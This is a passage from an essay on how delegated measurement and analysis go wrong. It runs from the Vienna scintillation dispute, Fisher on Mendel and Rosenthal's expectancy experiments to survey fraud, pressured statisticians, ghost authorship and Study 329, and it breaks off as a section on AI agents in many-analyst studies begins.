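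Vienna had a plausible explanation for its disagreement with Cambridge. Kirsch and Pettersson (1927), in *Über die Atomzertrümmerung durch a-Partikeln*, argued that the Cambridge counters were missing the faint flashes made by slow protons. From 1921 to 1924, Cambridge widened the visible area of the screen from 8 to 50 square millimetres but kept the numerical aperture of the lens, a measure of its light-gathering power, at 0.45. Vienna raised the aperture from 0.45 to 0.80, which gathered more light but narrowed the view. Kirsch and Pettersson also found that radium sources made the whole screen glow. Counts rose as the glow faded during an experiment, often to double or more after allowing for the weakening of the source. They compared the faint flashes to stars coming out in the evening. For some experiments they switched to polonium, which left the screen dark.

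They could also cite an awkward precedent. Rutherford had once concluded that aluminium gave no noticeable number of protons, but in 1921, with a better microscope, he and Chadwick reported that it gave more than nitrogen did.

To compare microscopes, Kirsch and Pettersson recruited a visiting American physicist, R. L. Hasche, in the spring of 1926. They picked him because he had excellent eyes and little or no experience of counting, so that he could have no preconceptions about the result. But Hasche was testing how well each microscope showed faint flashes, so the test could not show whether the regular counters also saw flashes that weren't there.

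Chadwick, for his part, tested counters against each other with a method that Hans Geiger and a colleague had devised in Berlin. Two people watch the same screen through separate microscopes, and each taps a key at every flash. If there are N flashes, and the observers catch fractions λ₁ and λ₂ of them, then

N₁ = λ₁N,  N₂ = λ₂N,  C = λ₁λ₂N

where N₁ and N₂ are the two totals and C is the number of flashes that both observers recorded. Dividing gives N = N₁N₂/C. If one observer taps 90 times, the other 80 times, and 72 of the taps coincide, there were 100 flashes, and the observers caught 90% and 80% of them.

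In 1926 Chadwick declared the Cambridge counters trustworthy on this basis, but the method couldn't settle the argument. Suppose another 50 flashes were too faint for either person to see. The two totals and the coincidences would stay the same, so the formula would still give 100. This is the kind of correlated error that Vienna alleged. Imagined flashes also distort the results. If the first observer adds ten imaginary ones, N₁ becomes 100, the formula gives 111 flashes, and the second observer's efficiency appears to fall to 72%, even though the error was the first observer's.

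Hughes found that Chadwick was less confident in his notebooks than in his paper. The tests worked only at about ten to fifteen flashes a minute, less than half the normal experimental rate, because the taps were hard to match at higher rates.

### Chadwick in Vienna

Pettersson's visit to Cambridge in May 1927 settled nothing. Chadwick arrived in Vienna on 7 December and proposed to concentrate on carbon, where the two laboratories disagreed completely. That Saturday evening they made a short run, firing alpha particles from polonium at carbon. Chadwick saw no protons, but he told Rutherford that two of the Vienna counters "managed to find a few".

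On Monday 12 December, with Pettersson away for most of the day, Chadwick took charge. He left the apparatus alone and had the women count as usual, but he chose the order of the counts. He wrote to Rutherford that he had run the women up and down the scale "like a cat on a piano". He switched between thin and thick absorbers, and between carbon under bombardment and carbon with the alpha particles cut off, so that the counters could not tell what the next count should show.

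Hughes prints the results from Chadwick's letter. Each count lasted twenty seconds.

| What reached the screen | Flashes in each count | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Thin absorber: scattered alpha particles and any protons | 13, 7, 11 | 10.3 |
| Thicker absorber: protons only | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 |
| Thicker still | 3, 3, 0, 1, 2 | 1.8 |
| Thicker still | 1, 5, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| Thickest | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
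| Alpha particles cut off | 1, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 2, 3 | 2.25 |

In the last row, no alpha particles were hitting the carbon, but the counters still reported 2.25 flashes per count, slightly more than when there should have been protons to see. Some of these flashes may have been real, caused by stray radioactivity, and others imaginary. Either way, the carbon was adding nothing that the counters could detect.

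These numbers are small enough that chance could hide a real yield of up to about half a flash per count. The three middle rows total 25 flashes in fifteen counts, against 18 in eight counts with the alpha particles cut off. Chadwick told Rutherford at the time that the results made it doubtful that much came from carbon but did not prove that nothing did. The thin-absorber counts show that the women could see flashes from alpha particles, but these are brighter than flashes from slow protons, so this does not fully answer the complaint about faint flashes.

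The Vienna group could not have been seeing protons from carbon when it used polonium, however good its microscopes were. Calculated from the nuclear masses known today, the energy needed to knock a proton out of ordinary carbon with an alpha particle is about 5 million electronvolts. A polonium alpha particle carries 5.3 million, but about a quarter of that goes into the motion of the struck nucleus, which leaves only about 4 million for the reaction.

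### What the visit settled

Chadwick repeated the trials the next day and told Pettersson, who was furious. Meyer was also furious when he heard, but he offered to retract the Vienna results publicly. Chadwick declined, and they agreed to drop the subject.

Leaving the recount unpublished spared Vienna a humiliation, but Hughes points out that it also suited Cambridge. Rutherford's own evidence for the atomic nucleus rested largely on scintillation counts, and a public scandal about counting might have cast doubt on it. It left other physicists worse off. Walther Bothe and a colleague in Berlin, who had already tried to settle the dispute with an electrical counter, kept working on it, apparently without knowing about the recount. Pettersson published a revised paper on carbon, toned down at Meyer's suggestion. A physicist who relied on the journals in 1928 would have found two respectable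 laboratories in disagreement and no mention of the recount, the best test anyone had made.

Chadwick privately set two students to study scintillation counting itself. They compared three trained counters with twelve untrained ones and found that the untrained counters were less consistent and differed more from one another. This supports training, though consistency is a weak test if training also teaches people what they should see. Laboratories soon began replacing human counters with electrical devices. In Vienna, Marietta Blau developed a way of recording particles as tracks in photographic film, which other people could examine later, unlike flashes. Forstner (2022), in *Laboratory Life Instead of Nuclear Weapons*, describes the Vienna scintillation method as flawed and notes that by the 1930s Blau's films could detect single protons.

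Historians disagree about what Chadwick had shown. Roger Stuewer's 1985 study, the standard account, treats the episode mainly as a case of counters reporting the results they knew their colleagues expected. This fits Chadwick's own view that people easily imagine scintillations. Hughes draws heavily on Stuewer but puts more weight on authority. On his reading, the Vienna group got consistent results under its own procedures and lost them when Chadwick imposed Cambridge's. Nobody from Vienna ever took charge of a Cambridge experiment in the same way. Hughes also suggests that Meyer gave in so fast because he knew how badly people can judge what they see in a dark room. In 1924, Meyer and a colleague had exposed a spirit medium by reproducing the medium's levitations in one.

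Hughes is right that the inspection was one-sided, and a few sessions of counting could not discredit everything that Vienna had reported. But hiding the order of the counts was a sound test, not only a local custom. If carbon gives off protons, it does so whether or not the counter knows that the alpha particles are on, so a real effect should still appear when the order is hidden. The cause of the earlier counts is less certain. The counters' expectations are the most likely cause, but the letters that Hughes prints don't include a matching run in which the same women counted in a known order. Stray flashes that nobody subtracted properly may also have contributed.

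The atmosphere may have mattered too. Elizabeth Rona, one of the Vienna researchers, remembered Chadwick as cold and unfriendly, and recalled that the only sound during the trials was the rattling of his keys. Nervous counters might miss faint flashes, but that would not explain why they reported so many with the alpha particles off.

Other instruments in Vienna had seemed to support the counters' results. Georg Stetter built an apparatus that sorted fragments by mass, and its results agreed with those of Kirsch and Pettersson. But it still relied on a person at a microscope counting flashes on a zinc sulphide screen, so it shared the weakness it was supposed to check. R. Holoubek used a cloud chamber, which makes particle tracks visible in vapour and didn't depend on anyone counting flashes. Holoubek also thought that his early results confirmed the disintegration of carbon, so the counters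 can't account for all of Vienna's mistaken evidence.

### The women at the microscopes

Chadwick's letters call the three Vienna counters "girls" and don't name them. *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Interwar Vienna* (Rentetzi, 2004) shows that the institute's women in general were experienced researchers or students in training, not support staff who knew nothing about nuclear physics and told their employers what they wanted to hear. Women made up more than a third of the institute's personnel between 1919 and 1934. Rentetzi's dissertation, *Gender, Politics, and Radioactivity Research in Vienna, 1910-1938* (2003), supports this account. It counts women as 43 of the 113 scientists listed in the institute's annual reports and 32 of the 96 authors in its publications, and finds that they published at about the same rate as the men.

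Elisabeth Kara-Michailova published with Pettersson on how to distinguish proton flashes from alpha-particle flashes, one of the main points in dispute. In an April 1928 report, Pettersson wrote that each team member had a research topic and also helped with other people's, so someone who counted flashes for a colleague might also be running her own experiment.

Rentetzi is also sceptical of the common explanation that women went into radioactivity because they tolerated tedious work better than men. She points out that only Vienna and Marie Curie's laboratory in Paris had a large share of women researchers, while Rutherford had none among his students or collaborators in Cambridge in the 1920s. Counting was just as tedious in Cambridge, so if tolerance for tedium were the reason, many women should have worked there too. She gives more weight to the politics of Vienna under the Social Democrats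 and to directors such as Meyer, who welcomed women.

The recount looks different if the counters were trained physicists. They presumably knew what their group's theory predicted for carbon, and that knowledge would have made them more open to the influence of expectation. An assistant who doesn't understand the experiment may still pick up cues from the person in charge, but an expert colleague hardly needs cues to know which result is expected. The counters' training would also make it harder to blame the women alone for the failure of an otherwise sound experiment. Kirsch and Pettersson designed the procedure, chose to let people count without hiding the conditions from them, and signed the papers.

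### Mendel's peas

Somebody could repeat the Vienna counts in the laboratory, but the statistician R. A. Fisher had only printed totals to work with when he suggested, in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), that an assistant had tampered with Mendel's pea data.

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno), published his experiments on pea plants in 1866. When he crossed plants from round-seeded and wrinkled-seeded lines, all the offspring had round seeds. In the next generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to the three-to-one ratio his theory predicts. Other traits behaved in the same way.

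Fisher used a standard measure of fit called chi-squared. For each category, take the difference between the observed and expected numbers, square it, and divide by the expected number; then add up the results. For the 7,324 seeds, the theory predicts 5,493 round and 1,831 wrinkled. Both counts are off by 19, so

χ² = 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831 ≈ 0.26

If the theory is right and chance alone causes the deviations, a comparison like this one gives a value of 1 on average. When many comparisons are added up, a very large total means that the theory fits badly. Fisher was interested in totals that were too small. He added up comparisons from all of Mendel's experiments. The total should have been about 84, but it was 41.6. Honest sampling from a correct theory would give a total that low or lower only about seven times in 100,000.

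More strangely, Fisher found that Mendel's results matched his expectation even in a set of experiments where that expectation was slightly wrong. Mendel wanted to know which of the plants showing a dominant trait were hybrids, which carry the other version of the trait without showing it. In theory, two out of three should be. He grew ten offspring from each plant and called the parent pure if all ten showed the dominant trait. But each offspring of a hybrid has a three-in-four chance of showing it, so a hybrid passes as pure with probability (3/4)^10, or about 5.6%. Among 600 plants, Mendel should therefore have identified about 378 hybrids rather than 400, but he reported 399. Fisher put the chance of a deviation that large, in that direction, at about one in 29.

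This is weaker evidence than the figure of seven in 100,000, but in some ways more troubling, because the data match the prediction Mendel would have made if he had overlooked the misclassified hybrids, and they match it better than they match what his plants should have shown.

Fisher concluded that the data from most of Mendel's experiments had been falsified to agree with Mendel's expectations. One possibility Fisher raised was that Mendel "was deceived by some assistant who knew too well what was expected", but he gave no direct evidence for this, such as a name, a letter or a notebook. The explanation allowed him to go on admiring Mendel, whose theory he considered correct and brilliantly worked out.

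Geneticists and statisticians have since suggested other explanations. Sewall Wright argued in 1966 that small unconscious tallying errors in favour of the expected numbers could account for much of the closeness. Some peas are hard to class as round or wrinkled, so whoever sorts them has discretion. Daniel Hartl and Daniel Fairbanks, in *Mud Sticks* (2007), defended Mendel and questioned Fisher's assumption that Mendel had relied on exactly ten offspring per plant. If he grew fifteen, only about 1.3% of hybrids would pass as pure, which would explain the 399 but not the overall fit.

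Ana Pires and João Branco proposed in 2010 that Mendel repeated some experiments that came out badly and reported the better result. His own paper describes one repeated test. The first trial, of 100 plants, gave 60 hybrids and 40 pure ones, which he thought too far from two to one, so he did it again and got 65 and 35. He printed both that time. If he repeated other experiments and printed only the better result, selective reporting would explain much of the close fit between his results and the expected ratios, without any invented data.

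Fisher's calculation is good evidence that something other than chance affected the totals, but it can't identify who was responsible. Chi-squared would fall if a gardener altered counts to match what Mendel expected, if Mendel sorted doubtful peas to fit his theory, or if he repeated experiments that disappointed him. Mendel's working notes are lost, so there is no record of who counted what. The gardener explanation has the least support, because it requires a second person whose counting nobody has documented and a deception that Mendel failed to notice for years. Unconscious sorting requires only a counter who knew the theory, as Mendel certainly did.

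### Blaming the helper

Samuel Morton, a physician in Philadelphia, collected hundreds of human skulls in the first half of the nineteenth century and compared their volumes to rank the races. He first measured the skulls by filling them with seed, and later switched to lead shot, which packs more evenly. He wrote that he had once employed someone to help with the measuring, had found errors in this person's figures, and had remeasured that part of the series himself.

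This was good practice, but it is thin evidence about the helper, because Morton was the only witness and did not name the person or say which way the errors ran. The direction matters because the biologist Stephen Jay Gould noticed in 1978 that the change from seed to shot had raised the average for African skulls by 5.4 cubic inches and the average for Caucasian skulls by only 1.8. Gould suspected that Morton had unconsciously packed the seed more loosely or tightly according to what he hoped to find. The helper's carelessness or the unevenness of the seed could also explain the difference. In 2011 a team led by Jason Lewis remeasured about half the collection and found Morton's shot measurements largely accurate, but this doesn't show who made the errors with the seed.

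Lead researchers wrote most of the surviving accounts, and blaming an assistant lets them explain a bad number without doubting their method, theory or judgement. Maskelyne assumed that the whole timing difference was Kinnebrook's fault, though part of it may have been his own. Some accusations are supported by independent evidence. Rounded digits in a transit book show that Kinnebrook was getting worse, and a table of counts made in an order the counters didn't know shows that the Vienna counters reported protons from carbon that could not have been there. Fisher had no such evidence against Mendel's assistant, and Morton left none against his. Testing whether people in general drift toward the results they expect takes controlled experiments, where researchers can vary what assistants believe and keep everything else the same.

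## Experiments, surveys and trial records on hired data collectors and statisticians

In an experiment published in 1963, Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist at the University of North Dakota, and his student Kermit Fode asked twelve psychology students to train five rats each to run to the darker arm of a T-shaped maze. They told six students that their rats came from a strain bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs came from a strain bred to be bad at them. All sixty were ordinary laboratory rats, and Journey2Psychology's *The Large Effects of Dr. Robert Rosenthal* (2019) emphasises that only the labels on their cages differed.

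Over five days, the "bright" rats averaged 2.3 correct runs a day and the "dull" rats 1.5. The "dull" rats refused to leave the start 29% of the time, compared with 11% for the "bright" rats. Students who thought they had bright rats also liked their rats more, and said they handled them more gently, than students who thought they had dull ones.

The handling may explain the result. A student who expects a clever rat may coax and stroke it, and a calm rat probably runs better. The student's records would then be accurate, but the student would have changed the rat. Alternatively, the student may count a hesitant rat's near miss as a correct run, which makes the record wrong. Rosenthal and Fode couldn't separate these two explanations. The second matters more for delegated measurement and calculation, because a measurer's expectations don't change the position of a star's image on a glass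 plate.

In 2014, Frank Tuyttens and colleagues isolated the recording step by having students score the same video footage of farm animals twice, with different information about the animals each time. The scores shifted toward what the information suggested.

### Doubts about the expectation experiments

Rosenthal and Fode's experiment was small. It used sixty rats, but rats trained by the same student were all exposed to that student's habits, so the effective sample size was twelve, the number of students.

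Critics also attacked the larger body of work that followed. In 1968 Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed 31 experiments on experimenters' expectations and judged that 19 had not clearly demonstrated an effect. They complained that some researchers had searched their data for a significant difference after the overall test showed none.

In another of Rosenthal and Fode's experiments, student experimenters heard what ratings to expect, then asked people to rate how successful strangers looked in photographs. Chow (1994), in *The Experimenter's Expectancy Effect*, had three groups run this test under two conditions, with different information about the expected result. The ratings showed no sign of an expectation effect.

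In response to such failures, Rosenthal and Donald Rubin collected 345 studies in 1978 and found that roughly a third were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one in twenty. If there were no effect, those 115 or so significant results would have come from about 2,300 experiments, so nearly 2,000 failures would have to be unpublished. That seems unlikely. But the calculation assumes that each researcher ran one honest test, which Barber and Silver doubted. A researcher who tries several analyses needs far fewer failed experiments to get a significant result.

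The effect is probably real in some settings and weak or absent in others. In the photo test, the experimenter can affect the rating only by influencing the person who gives it, whereas a student scoring a doubtful run in a maze influences the record directly. No single figure for the effect's size can be carried over from rats to star plates or clinical data.

### How often people write down the wrong number

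Rosenthal also looked for bias in recording errors. In *How Often Are Our Numbers Wrong?* (1978), he combined 21 studies in which someone had checked observers' records for mistakes. Of nearly 140,000 observations, about 1% were wrong. About two thirds of these mistakes favoured the observer's hypothesis, compared with the roughly half expected if they were unbiased.

That means ten errors in every thousand observations, six or seven of them favourable and three or four unfavourable. A surplus of three in a thousand will rarely change a conclusion, but it can when a result is close to a threshold. In the coin-tossing example, miscounting a single toss would make 14 heads look significant.

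The 1% is a poor guide to any particular laboratory because the 21 studies were the ones where a check existed, not a random sample of research. The checkers may also have had expectations, particularly if they were looking for evidence that observers are biased.

Errors in calculations are easier to find, because a reader can sometimes redo them from the published numbers. Suppose a paper compares two groups and reports t = 2.00, with 28 degrees of freedom and p < 0.05. The t value is the difference between the groups divided by its estimated uncertainty, and the degrees of freedom reflect the sample size. Together, t and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, which is about 0.055, so the paper wrongly reported the difference as significant.

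Marjan Bakker and Jelte Wicherts recalculated statistical results reported in psychology journals. Gelman (2011) quotes their findings in *More bad news*. About 18% of the results were incorrectly reported, and around 15% of the articles contained at least one result that changed from significant to insignificant, or the reverse, when recalculated. The errors often matched the researchers' expectations.

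Rosenthal's 1% is an error rate for single observations, while Bakker and Wicherts's 18% is for finished test results, each of which depends on many observations and several steps. We can't tell from either figure why the errors tended to favor the researchers' hypotheses. Researchers may misread numbers as what they hope to see, or they may make mistakes in both directions and then correct only the unwelcome ones.

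### Checking only the disappointing results

Suppose an unbiased assistant makes 1,000 calculations, 50 of which contain errors. Half of the errors favor the lead researcher's hypothesis, and half count against it.

The lead researcher reads the results and sends the disappointing ones back to be rechecked. This catches all 25 errors that made a result look worse. Nobody rechecks the pleasing results, so the other 25 errors remain.

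| | Errors favouring the hypothesis | Errors against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Rechecking only disappointing results | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Rechecking a random half | about 12 or 13 | about 12 or 13 | about 25 |

The checking raised the share of correct calculations from 95% to 97.5%. But if every error shifts a result by two points, the average of the thousand results, which was correct before the checking, is now 0.05 points too high. With more or larger errors, the checking could produce an apparent effect where none exists. Rechecking a random half of the calculations would have removed about as many errors without skewing the remaining ones in one direction.

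One-sided checking could also produce Rosenthal's two-thirds figure. If there are again 25 errors on each side, and people catch half of the unfavourable ones and none of the favourable ones, 25 favourable errors and about 12 unfavourable ones remain, so about two thirds of the remaining errors support the hypothesis. Rosenthal's figures fit both an expectation effect and ordinary slips followed by selective correction, and someone who sees only the final records can't tell which happened.

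Surprising results are often mistakes, so researchers are right to recheck them. But they introduce bias if they check welcome results less carefully. An assistant who knows which results the lead researcher questions may also start checking those first, which biases the results before the lead researcher sees them.

### Roth's hired hands

The students in Rosenthal's experiments presumably wanted their rats to do as predicted, but many paid assistants don't care how a study comes out. The sociologist Julius Roth argued in *Hired Hand Research* (1966) that this indifference causes a different problem, because hired hands have no stake in the research and simply aim to turn in results that will "pass inspection".

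One of his cases came from an assistant on a project that recorded how patients behaved on a hospital ward. Observers were supposed to watch for 90 minutes at a time and then code what they had seen. They began arriving late and leaving early, and eventually wrote up sessions they had not attended, relying on what they already knew of the ward and the patients.

The coding scheme had a question mark for conversations that an observer could not hear, and the observers entered more of them as they grew tired of the work. Every two months, the project tested whether two observers coded the same scene the same way. The observers thought the categories were arbitrary and dreaded these tests, so on test days they cooperated to raise the agreement score to 0.70, which kept the project going.

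This is the same problem as the copying at the Almanac, except that Maskelyne's comparer could find the copyists because he saw all of both sheets. Roth's observers knew when the test was coming, so their agreement score described only the test days. The lead researcher would have seen a respectable score and had no reason to suspect this.

Roth thought such conduct was a predictable result of how the work was organised, and compared it to factory workers limiting their output. An interviewer who skips the follow-up questions on a long questionnaire is saving effort, as a machinist might.

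Roth's evidence is a few stories told by people who had taken part in the cheating or seen it. He chose them to illustrate his argument, so they can't show how common the cheating was. They are good evidence of how it could go undetected, and the confessions are fairly credible because the tellers had nothing obvious to gain. The stories are weaker evidence of how the cheating affected conclusions, because Roth had no correct ward observations to compare with the invented ones.

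A South African panel survey, which interviewed the same households repeatedly, allows that comparison. According to the World Bank's *When bad people do good surveys*, the survey's managers selected 991 households to verify and reached 781 of them. Interviewers had invented all of the interview in 322 cases and part of it in 223, about 7.3% of the respondents in that round. The managers interviewed these people again, so two economists, Finn and Ranchhod, had both a faked and a corrected version of the data.

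The averages hardly differed. Measures of change from one round to the next differed more, and although the differences were still small, some of the conclusions changed. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose 60% of people have jobs in both rounds, and 10% of people gain or lose a job between rounds. An interviewer who fakes answers at random, but records about 60% of people as having jobs, will contradict the person's earlier answer 48% of the time. If 73 of 1,000 interviews are fake, the share with jobs stays at 60%, but about 128 people seem to have gained or lost a job instead of 100.

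Like the Almanac's copyists, these interviewers wanted to finish their work, not to change anyone's view of the South African labour market. A lead researcher would miss them by looking only for assistants with a motive to favour one conclusion, or by checking only whether the averages look plausible.

### What clients ask statisticians to do

Hired statisticians usually know what they are calculating and why, so they have more discretion than Roth's observers. They can also resist inappropriate requests. In 2018 Min Qi Wang, Alice Yan and Ralph Katz published a survey of American consulting biostatisticians, who analyse medical data for other researchers. It asked how often they had received each of 18 kinds of inappropriate request in the previous five years.

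Technology Networks' *1 in 4 Statisticians Asked to Commit Scientific Fraud* gives some of the results. Of the 390 respondents, 3% said they had been asked to falsify the statistical significance of a result, 7% to change data, and 55% to underreport results that were not significant. The headline comes from the 24% who said they had been asked to remove or alter records to better support the hypothesis.

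Here the client puts pressure on the analyst, most often by asking for selective reporting. An analyst who refuses is a check on the client, and a client who switches to a more obliging analyst loses that check.

The headline is too strong, though, because removing a record is often right, for instance when a patient appears twice or has an impossible blood pressure. Removal becomes misconduct when the purpose is to get the desired answer, and the respondents had to infer the purpose. Shuster and Delcher, who reanalysed the survey with data supplied by Katz, regard this as its more serious limitation (*A Wake-Up Call to Statistical Consultants*, 2019). They add that people may misremember how many requests they received or when.

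The number of people who declined to answer is unclear. Technology Networks reports that the researchers surveyed 522 statisticians, which makes the response rate 75%. Shuster and Delcher say that 800 people were asked, which makes it 49%. People who had received an outrageous request may have been more likely to respond. If 800 people were asked and none of the 410 who didn't respond had received such a request, the 24% would fall to about 12%.

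Shuster and Delcher made this cautious assumption when they combined the three worst kinds of request. They still estimated that more than 1,800 of the American Statistical Association's 17,400 members had received at least one in five years, and more than 3,000 altogether. This estimate may be less cautious than it looks. The survey team started with 4,000 members and removed only 126 for not mainly doing biostatistical consulting or data analysis, which seems very few for a general statistical society. For the pilot study, Katz and colleagues recruited from members who had registered as specialists in biomedical consulting. If the 4,000 came from a similar list, their rate is weak evidence about the other members, and the estimate of 1,800 is too high.

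The survey counted inappropriate requests but did not establish how many analysts complied. It also could not count analysts who guessed what a client wanted and supplied it without being asked, so a laboratory with an especially obliging statistician might produce no inappropriate requests.

Milder pressure seems to be common elsewhere too. *Interpretation of statistical findings in randomised trials* (Hemming, Kudrna and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 clinical trial statisticians, mostly in Britain and Australia. Asked about pressure to put a positive spin on findings, 10% said it was frequent, 34% occasional and 56% rare. Nearly all thought the team should interpret the results together, but 29% said the principal investigator usually drove the interpretation. One wrote of being "the only statistician in a room of excitable clinicians".

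The invitations passed through administrators and heads of units, so nobody knows how many statisticians saw and ignored them. The answers are still useful because they are not one-sided. Some respondents said journal editors pushed them toward a simple yes or no, while others said an editor had helped them resist colleagues who wanted to overstate the finding. Respondents also admitted statisticians had helped to teach the bad habits.

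### The statisticians missing from the author lists

Readers need to know who an analyst was to judge whether the analyst came under pressure. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) found in *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* that readers usually could not identify the analyst in drug company trials. They compared the protocol, the plan submitted before a trial began, with the published article for 44 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995.

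A trial counted as having a ghost author if someone who wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the manuscript was not named in the article, even in the acknowledgements. Of the 44 trials, 33 (75%) had ghost authors. (The results section gives the number as 31 with the same percentage, which must be a slip, because 31 of 44 is 70%.) In 31 trials the ghost authors included statisticians. Only three articles named a statistician as an author.

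None of the protocols gave the clinical investigators, the doctors who ran the trial and signed the article, a role in analysing the data. In 26 of them, the company explicitly reserved the analysis or the writing for itself. The named authors were responsible for the conclusion, but someone they did not employ had done the analysis, and readers could not tell who.

Earlier researchers had asked authors whether anyone was missing from the author list, and got much lower figures, 13% in a survey covering six medical journals and 11% among people who had written Cochrane reviews, which summarise medical evidence. The figures were lower partly because those surveys included many articles with no company behind them. But Wager (2007) notes in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians* that authors also have an obvious reason not to admit that they left somebody out. She adds that protocols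 can miss later changes of staff, because they date from the start of a trial.

Gøtzsche and colleagues had to infer many of the ghost authors. If a company had promised to do the statistics and no statistician appeared in the article, they concluded that one had been left out. They acknowledge that a named company author might have done the analysis without being a statistician, but they think this unlikely given the size of these companies' statistics departments.

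When a trial's statistician is unnamed, outsiders cannot question the person who made the analysis choices, and the statistician may have had no chance to object to the final text. The study did not test whether the analyses were biased, and an unnamed statistician may have done excellent work, since drug companies employ some very good ones. Gøtzsche and colleagues wanted journals to ask for the analyst's name and affiliation, and at least one journal had begun to require independent reanalysis of company trials. Wager preferred a list of what each person had done, because an editor could see that somebody was missing if no name appeared next to "data analysis".

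### Study 329

Documents from one drug trial show in more detail how a conclusion can change between the data and the article. In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, tested its antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents in Study 329. MDedge's *Paroxetine found neither safe nor effective adolescent depression* reports that 275 patients aged 12 to 18 received paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor the doctors who rated their moods were supposed to know who was taking what.

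This blinding protected the ratings but did not determine how they would be used. The protocol named two main outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, on which a higher score means worse depression. One was the average fall in the score. The other was the share of patients who "responded", meaning they finished with a score of 8 or less or at least halved their starting score.

Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors published the trial in 2001. By the protocol's definition, 60 of 90 patients on paroxetine (67%) and 48 of 87 on placebo (55%) had responded (p = 0.11). The article also reported the share who finished with a score of 8 or less, not counting those who had only halved their score. That share was 57 of 90 on paroxetine (63%) and 40 of 87 on placebo (46%) (p = 0.02).

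The two definitions differ over only eleven patients, three on paroxetine and eight on placebo. Their scores had halved but were still above 8. Leaving them out is defensible, since a patient whose score has halved may still be quite ill, and a doctor could reasonably care more about full recovery. But before the trial started, the company had chosen the definition that included them, and under that definition the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo.

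In 2008, Jon Jureidini, Leemon McHenry and Peter Mansfield counted at least 27 outcomes, using company documents released in court cases. The two main outcomes and six secondary ones in the protocol showed no significant benefit, while four of the outcomes added later did. The tests were far from independent, because they scored the same patients' moods in different ways, and a lucky group of patients would do well on several at once. The four significant results are therefore weaker evidence for the drug than they would be if the 27 tests had been independent, in which case a useless drug would produce four or more about 4% of the time.

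The original authors have said that the extra measures were chosen before anyone knew which patients had received which drug. If so, nobody picked them for their results, but somebody still chose to emphasise them over the measures in the protocol. The abstract concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective". The 1boringoldman blog post *study 329 vi* reprints those words beside the later reanalysis.

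SmithKline Beecham also delegated the drafting. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a communications company it hired produced every draft from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's final study report. The named authors contributed little to the revisions, and the article thanked the writer for "editorial assistance". An author who relied on those drafts would have been two steps removed from the data. The author list included two SmithKline Beecham employees, so readers could see that the company was involved, but not that its contractor had written the text.

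*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the trial's data using the outcomes specified in the protocol. Hamilton depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences that chance could easily explain (p = 0.20). Neither drug showed efficacy, and both increased harms, which for paroxetine included suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

The efficacy finding is more secure than the harms finding, because the protocol had fixed the outcomes long before and left the reanalysts little discretion. The harms finding required more judgement. *Sharing Individual Participant Data* explains that the team had the original case report forms for 34% of the patients and used them to reclassify some events, for example from "mood lability" to suicidality. The reanalysts were also open to an expectation effect, since one of them, Jureidini, was by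 then a well-known critic of the trial. The direction of their harms result is still believable, because in 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration had ordered antidepressants to carry a warning about suicidal thinking and behaviour in young people, based on many trials.

Study 329 is only partly a case of honest steering, because people in the company knew that the result was poor. An internal company paper of 1998 advised that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that efficacy had not been demonstrated. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The journal attached a formal warning to the article only on 30 September 2025, after a critic sued. A judge later dismissed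 the suit, as Gizmodo's *Judge kills lawsuit against infamous study that might have increased teen suicides* reports.

### Experiments, surveys and documents

The Study 329 documents show that the protocol named one set of outcomes and the abstract relied on another. A classroom experiment can't reveal that about a real trial, and a questionnaire would have revealed it only if respondents knew about the change and were willing to mention it. But the documents can't prove that an independent team would have written a more cautious article in 2001, because nobody ran the trial both with and without the sponsor doing the analysis. Rosenthal could say that the labels caused the difference between his two groups of students because he had handed out the labels himself.

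Surveys are better at showing how widespread a problem is, if the right people answer and remember correctly. Documents can also show this when someone collects them systematically. Gøtzsche and colleagues took every eligible trial from two committees, so their 75% is a fair estimate for company trials there in the mid-1990s, but it covers only missing names, not altered conclusions. The Study 329 papers do document an altered conclusion, but they became public because of lawsuits, and lawyers don't choose trials at random. Study 329 may therefore not be typical of company trials, though it isn't the only one with reporting problems. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, note that reanalyses have found major reporting problems in several influential trials.

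Le Noury's team could reach a different conclusion only because the protocol and the patients' data still existed and the company had given them access. Such access is unusual. When Bakker and Wicherts asked researchers for the raw data behind psychology articles with statistical errors, 24% sent it.

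## Experiments in which human teams and AI agents analyse the same data

In a many-analyst study, researchers give the same data and the same question to many analysts and compare the answers. With AI agents they can go further and run the same analyst again with one sentence of the instructions changed. (The method in *Inference after coding agents* (2026) relies on the same property, replaying an agent on resampled data to correct its p-values for selection.)

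### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

In 2014 the sociologists David Brady and Ryan Finnigan tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and found no general effect. Nate Breznau, Eike Rinke and colleagues later had 73 research teams test the same hypothesis, and published the results in 2022. The teams used data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in dozens of countries whether the government should be responsible for things like jobs, health care, pensions and housing.

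Each team could measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net arrivals over some period). It could analyse six survey questions separately or combine them into a scale, and it could include thirteen rich countries or every country available. A complete set of these choices is called a specification. The choices matter more than the size of the survey suggests, because everyone interviewed in the same country and year has the same immigration figure. Tens of thousands of respondents therefore provide at most a hundred or so separate values of immigration, much as Rosenthal and Fode's sixty rats had only twelve trainers.

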